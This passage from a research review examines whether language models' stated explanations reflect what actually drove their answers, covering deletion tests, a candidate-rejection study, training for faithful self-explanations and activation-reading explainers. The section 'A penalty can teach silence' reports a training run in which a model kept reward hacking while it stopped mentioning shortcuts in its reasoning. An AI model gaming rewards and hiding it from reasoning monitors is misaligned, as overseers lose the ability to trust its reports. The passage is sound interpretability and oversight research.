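These results show that the quoted passages often had little influence on the language models' predictions of trial completion, but they don't show that an outside explainer would explain those predictions better. The probe explained only its own predictions, which are simpler than a language model's. A language model may also have general knowledge about which trials tend to fail, and deleting a passage doesn't remove that knowledge. An honest explanation would have to mention that knowledge, but the prompt asked for quotations.

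The probe can also help a language model. Shen gave DeepSeek a list of the features found in each protocol, with the direction and strength of their association with the outcome in past trials. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy at predicting completion (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) rose from 61% to 71%. When Shen reversed the direction for every feature, balanced accuracy fell to 18 points below its level without the list. The model evidently used this outside evidence, which was in the prompt before the final answer.

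### Supplying the fact that was missing

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose among candidates with short profiles, then name one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi tested that reason by adding the missing fact to the profile.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile stating that the director died in 2010. (The sentence was false, but the test only needs the profile to contain a date.) When asked again, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall*. When the added sentence was about a Chilean football season instead, the model kept its original choice.

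Over many questions, the results were weaker. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi tested only the correct complaints. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question, about 380 cases allowed a comparison. Adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases where adding an irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7 cases. This difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but not with six candidates or with three other models.

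The clearest result was that, with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than to one the model had never mentioned. In 36 cases the sentence worked only for the rejected candidate, and in 9 it worked only for the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so perhaps any disturbance can push it into first place. Without irrelevant sentences for comparison, the test would have overstated the effect of the stated reason.

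Adding the missing fact usually changed nothing. The stated reason could still be faithful in some of these cases, because a candidate can have several faults, and a newly added date of death may itself show that the candidate was wrong. The cases where adding the fact did make a difference are also uncertain, because the added facts and the irrelevant sentences differed in how natural they sounded, and the main difference was no longer significant among the best-matched cases.

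In 17% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of the scoring program recorded the candidate the model had just rejected as the model's choice. Without the correction, Rastogi would have reported six significant differences instead of four.

### Training on words that changed the answer

If a model rarely gives faithful reasons, a developer can train it to do so. Human annotators can't supply the training examples because they don't know what influenced the model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* instead uses a deletion method, which treats the word that lowers the label's probability most when hidden as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", labelled negative, this might be "hate".

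The researchers trained separate versions of the Tulu 2 models, which are based on Llama 2, to explain themselves in three styles: listing the word that decided the label, rewriting the text with that word hidden, or replacing the word so that the label changes ("I love waking up early"). An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's label. Across three tasks, two model sizes and the three styles, training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

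The scores stayed low because hiding one word often isn't enough to change a label. On tweets, the smaller model's listed words passed the test 12% of the time before training and 30% afterwards. The words found by the deletion method passed only 34% of the time on a sample of tweets. The trained model had learned to imitate the deletion method quite well, but that method limited what it could learn. So the explanations still come from a separate explainer, and the language model learns to produce them without the repeated deletions.

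Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. When the models could list any number of words, training raised the smaller one's score on tweets from 22% to 45% and the larger one's from 23% to 44%. Training in one style of explanation also improved the others. For example, a model that had learned to list influential words was better at editing a text to change its own prediction. There were also signs that the improvement transferred to new classification tasks.

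### Rewarding a model for mentioning an influence

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to give full explanations that mention what influenced their answers. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model may answer that Jordan wants to be helpful, but if Jordan "secretly" stays late, it may answer that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If the word made no difference to the answer, the explanation shouldn't present it as a reason.

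The score is the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. A score of 1 means the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changes the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores 0.

Cheah and colleagues tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. For inserted words, this raised the correlation between its responses and the truth from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Although the models had become better at detecting this influence, they often still wrote that the word had no effect when asked for an explanation.

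During reinforcement learning, the model wrote explanations and received a reward of 1 when whether the explanation mentioned the inserted text matched whether that text had influenced the answer. The scores rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For the other type of insertion, phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. It reports exactly the same figures for supervised fine-tuning, so one pair may be a mistake.

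Reinforcement learning also worked on new datasets, with scores of up to 0.69, but it worked much less well on new types of influence. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.18 on the phrases about what someone believes. Training on those phrases didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This makes the method less useful in practice, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance what might influence a verdict. A fact-checking model trained to mention a user's opinion might still fail to mention that it relied on the word "worsens".

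The model could also have earned the reward by shifting its decisions towards outdated records, rather than by learning to describe its decisions. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answer, and they didn't update these records as the model changed. They acknowledge that they didn't measure this shift, or whether the model became less accurate at the tasks. UNIREX, likewise, gained faithfulness mainly by changing the verifier. The explanations in Cheah and colleagues' study also became shorter, which makes an unwanted mention less likely but gives the reader less to check.

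### A penalty can teach silence

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for *reward hacking* also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Reward hacking means getting a good grade through a shortcut, without doing the task as intended.

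During the run, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these measures cover the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Google describes only one small run of this kind, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in others.

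Cheah and colleagues also trained what a model writes about itself, but they rewarded explanations for agreeing with the model's behaviour, so leaving out a real influence lowered the reward. A penalty on mentions of shortcuts, by contrast, can fall either because the model stops taking them or because it stops writing about them, and someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which happened. If a developer penalised a claim verifier for explanations that mention weak reasons, such as the wording of the claim, the verifier could likewise stop mentioning those reasons while still relying on them.

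### Explainers that read internal activity

An explainer that reads a model's internal vectors doesn't depend on what the model writes. In another experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models to describe such vectors in words. They insert a vector from inside Llama 3.1 8B into the explainer's input in place of a word, and the explainer describes what kind of text produces that vector. For a vector that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

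The training examples were existing descriptions of features found by a sparse autoencoder. For features left out of training, a language model judged how well the new description matched the existing one. For complete vectors from ordinary text, another model used the description to predict where the vector's direction would be active, and the score was 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

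| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with existing descriptions (out of 100) | Predicting activity, ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained after learning to convert the vectors | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

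Llama 3 8B, an earlier release with similar vectors, explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. The larger 70-billion-parameter model was not a better explainer, though it improved greatly after learning to convert the smaller model's vectors into its own format. The advantage in this test therefore seems to come from compatible vectors, which a closely related model can share, and not from anything special about a model explaining itself. Compatible vectors also reduce the training data needed. Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training features.

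Even the best descriptions were only moderately accurate on ordinary text. Shen found a similar weakness in the names of the features used in the concept probe. In this test, a second language model received only a feature's name and had to identify the passages where the feature was active. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed a fairly strict version of the test. The other names might easily mislead a reader about what the features detect.

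A correct description of a feature still doesn't show that the verdict depended on it. To test for dependence, Li, Guo and colleagues changed the vectors and recorded how the output changed. For instance, they replaced a vector from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" and checked whether the answer changed from France to Italy. They then trained explainers to predict the result of each replacement. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the complete result for the original Qwen in 64% of cases. A trained Llama did so in 54%, and Qwen without training in 5%.

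So the copy was wrong about a third of the time on short factual sentences. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend such explanations as a quick way to learn about a model's internal activity. But they write that in high-stakes uses, people must always check the explanations against more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model itself.
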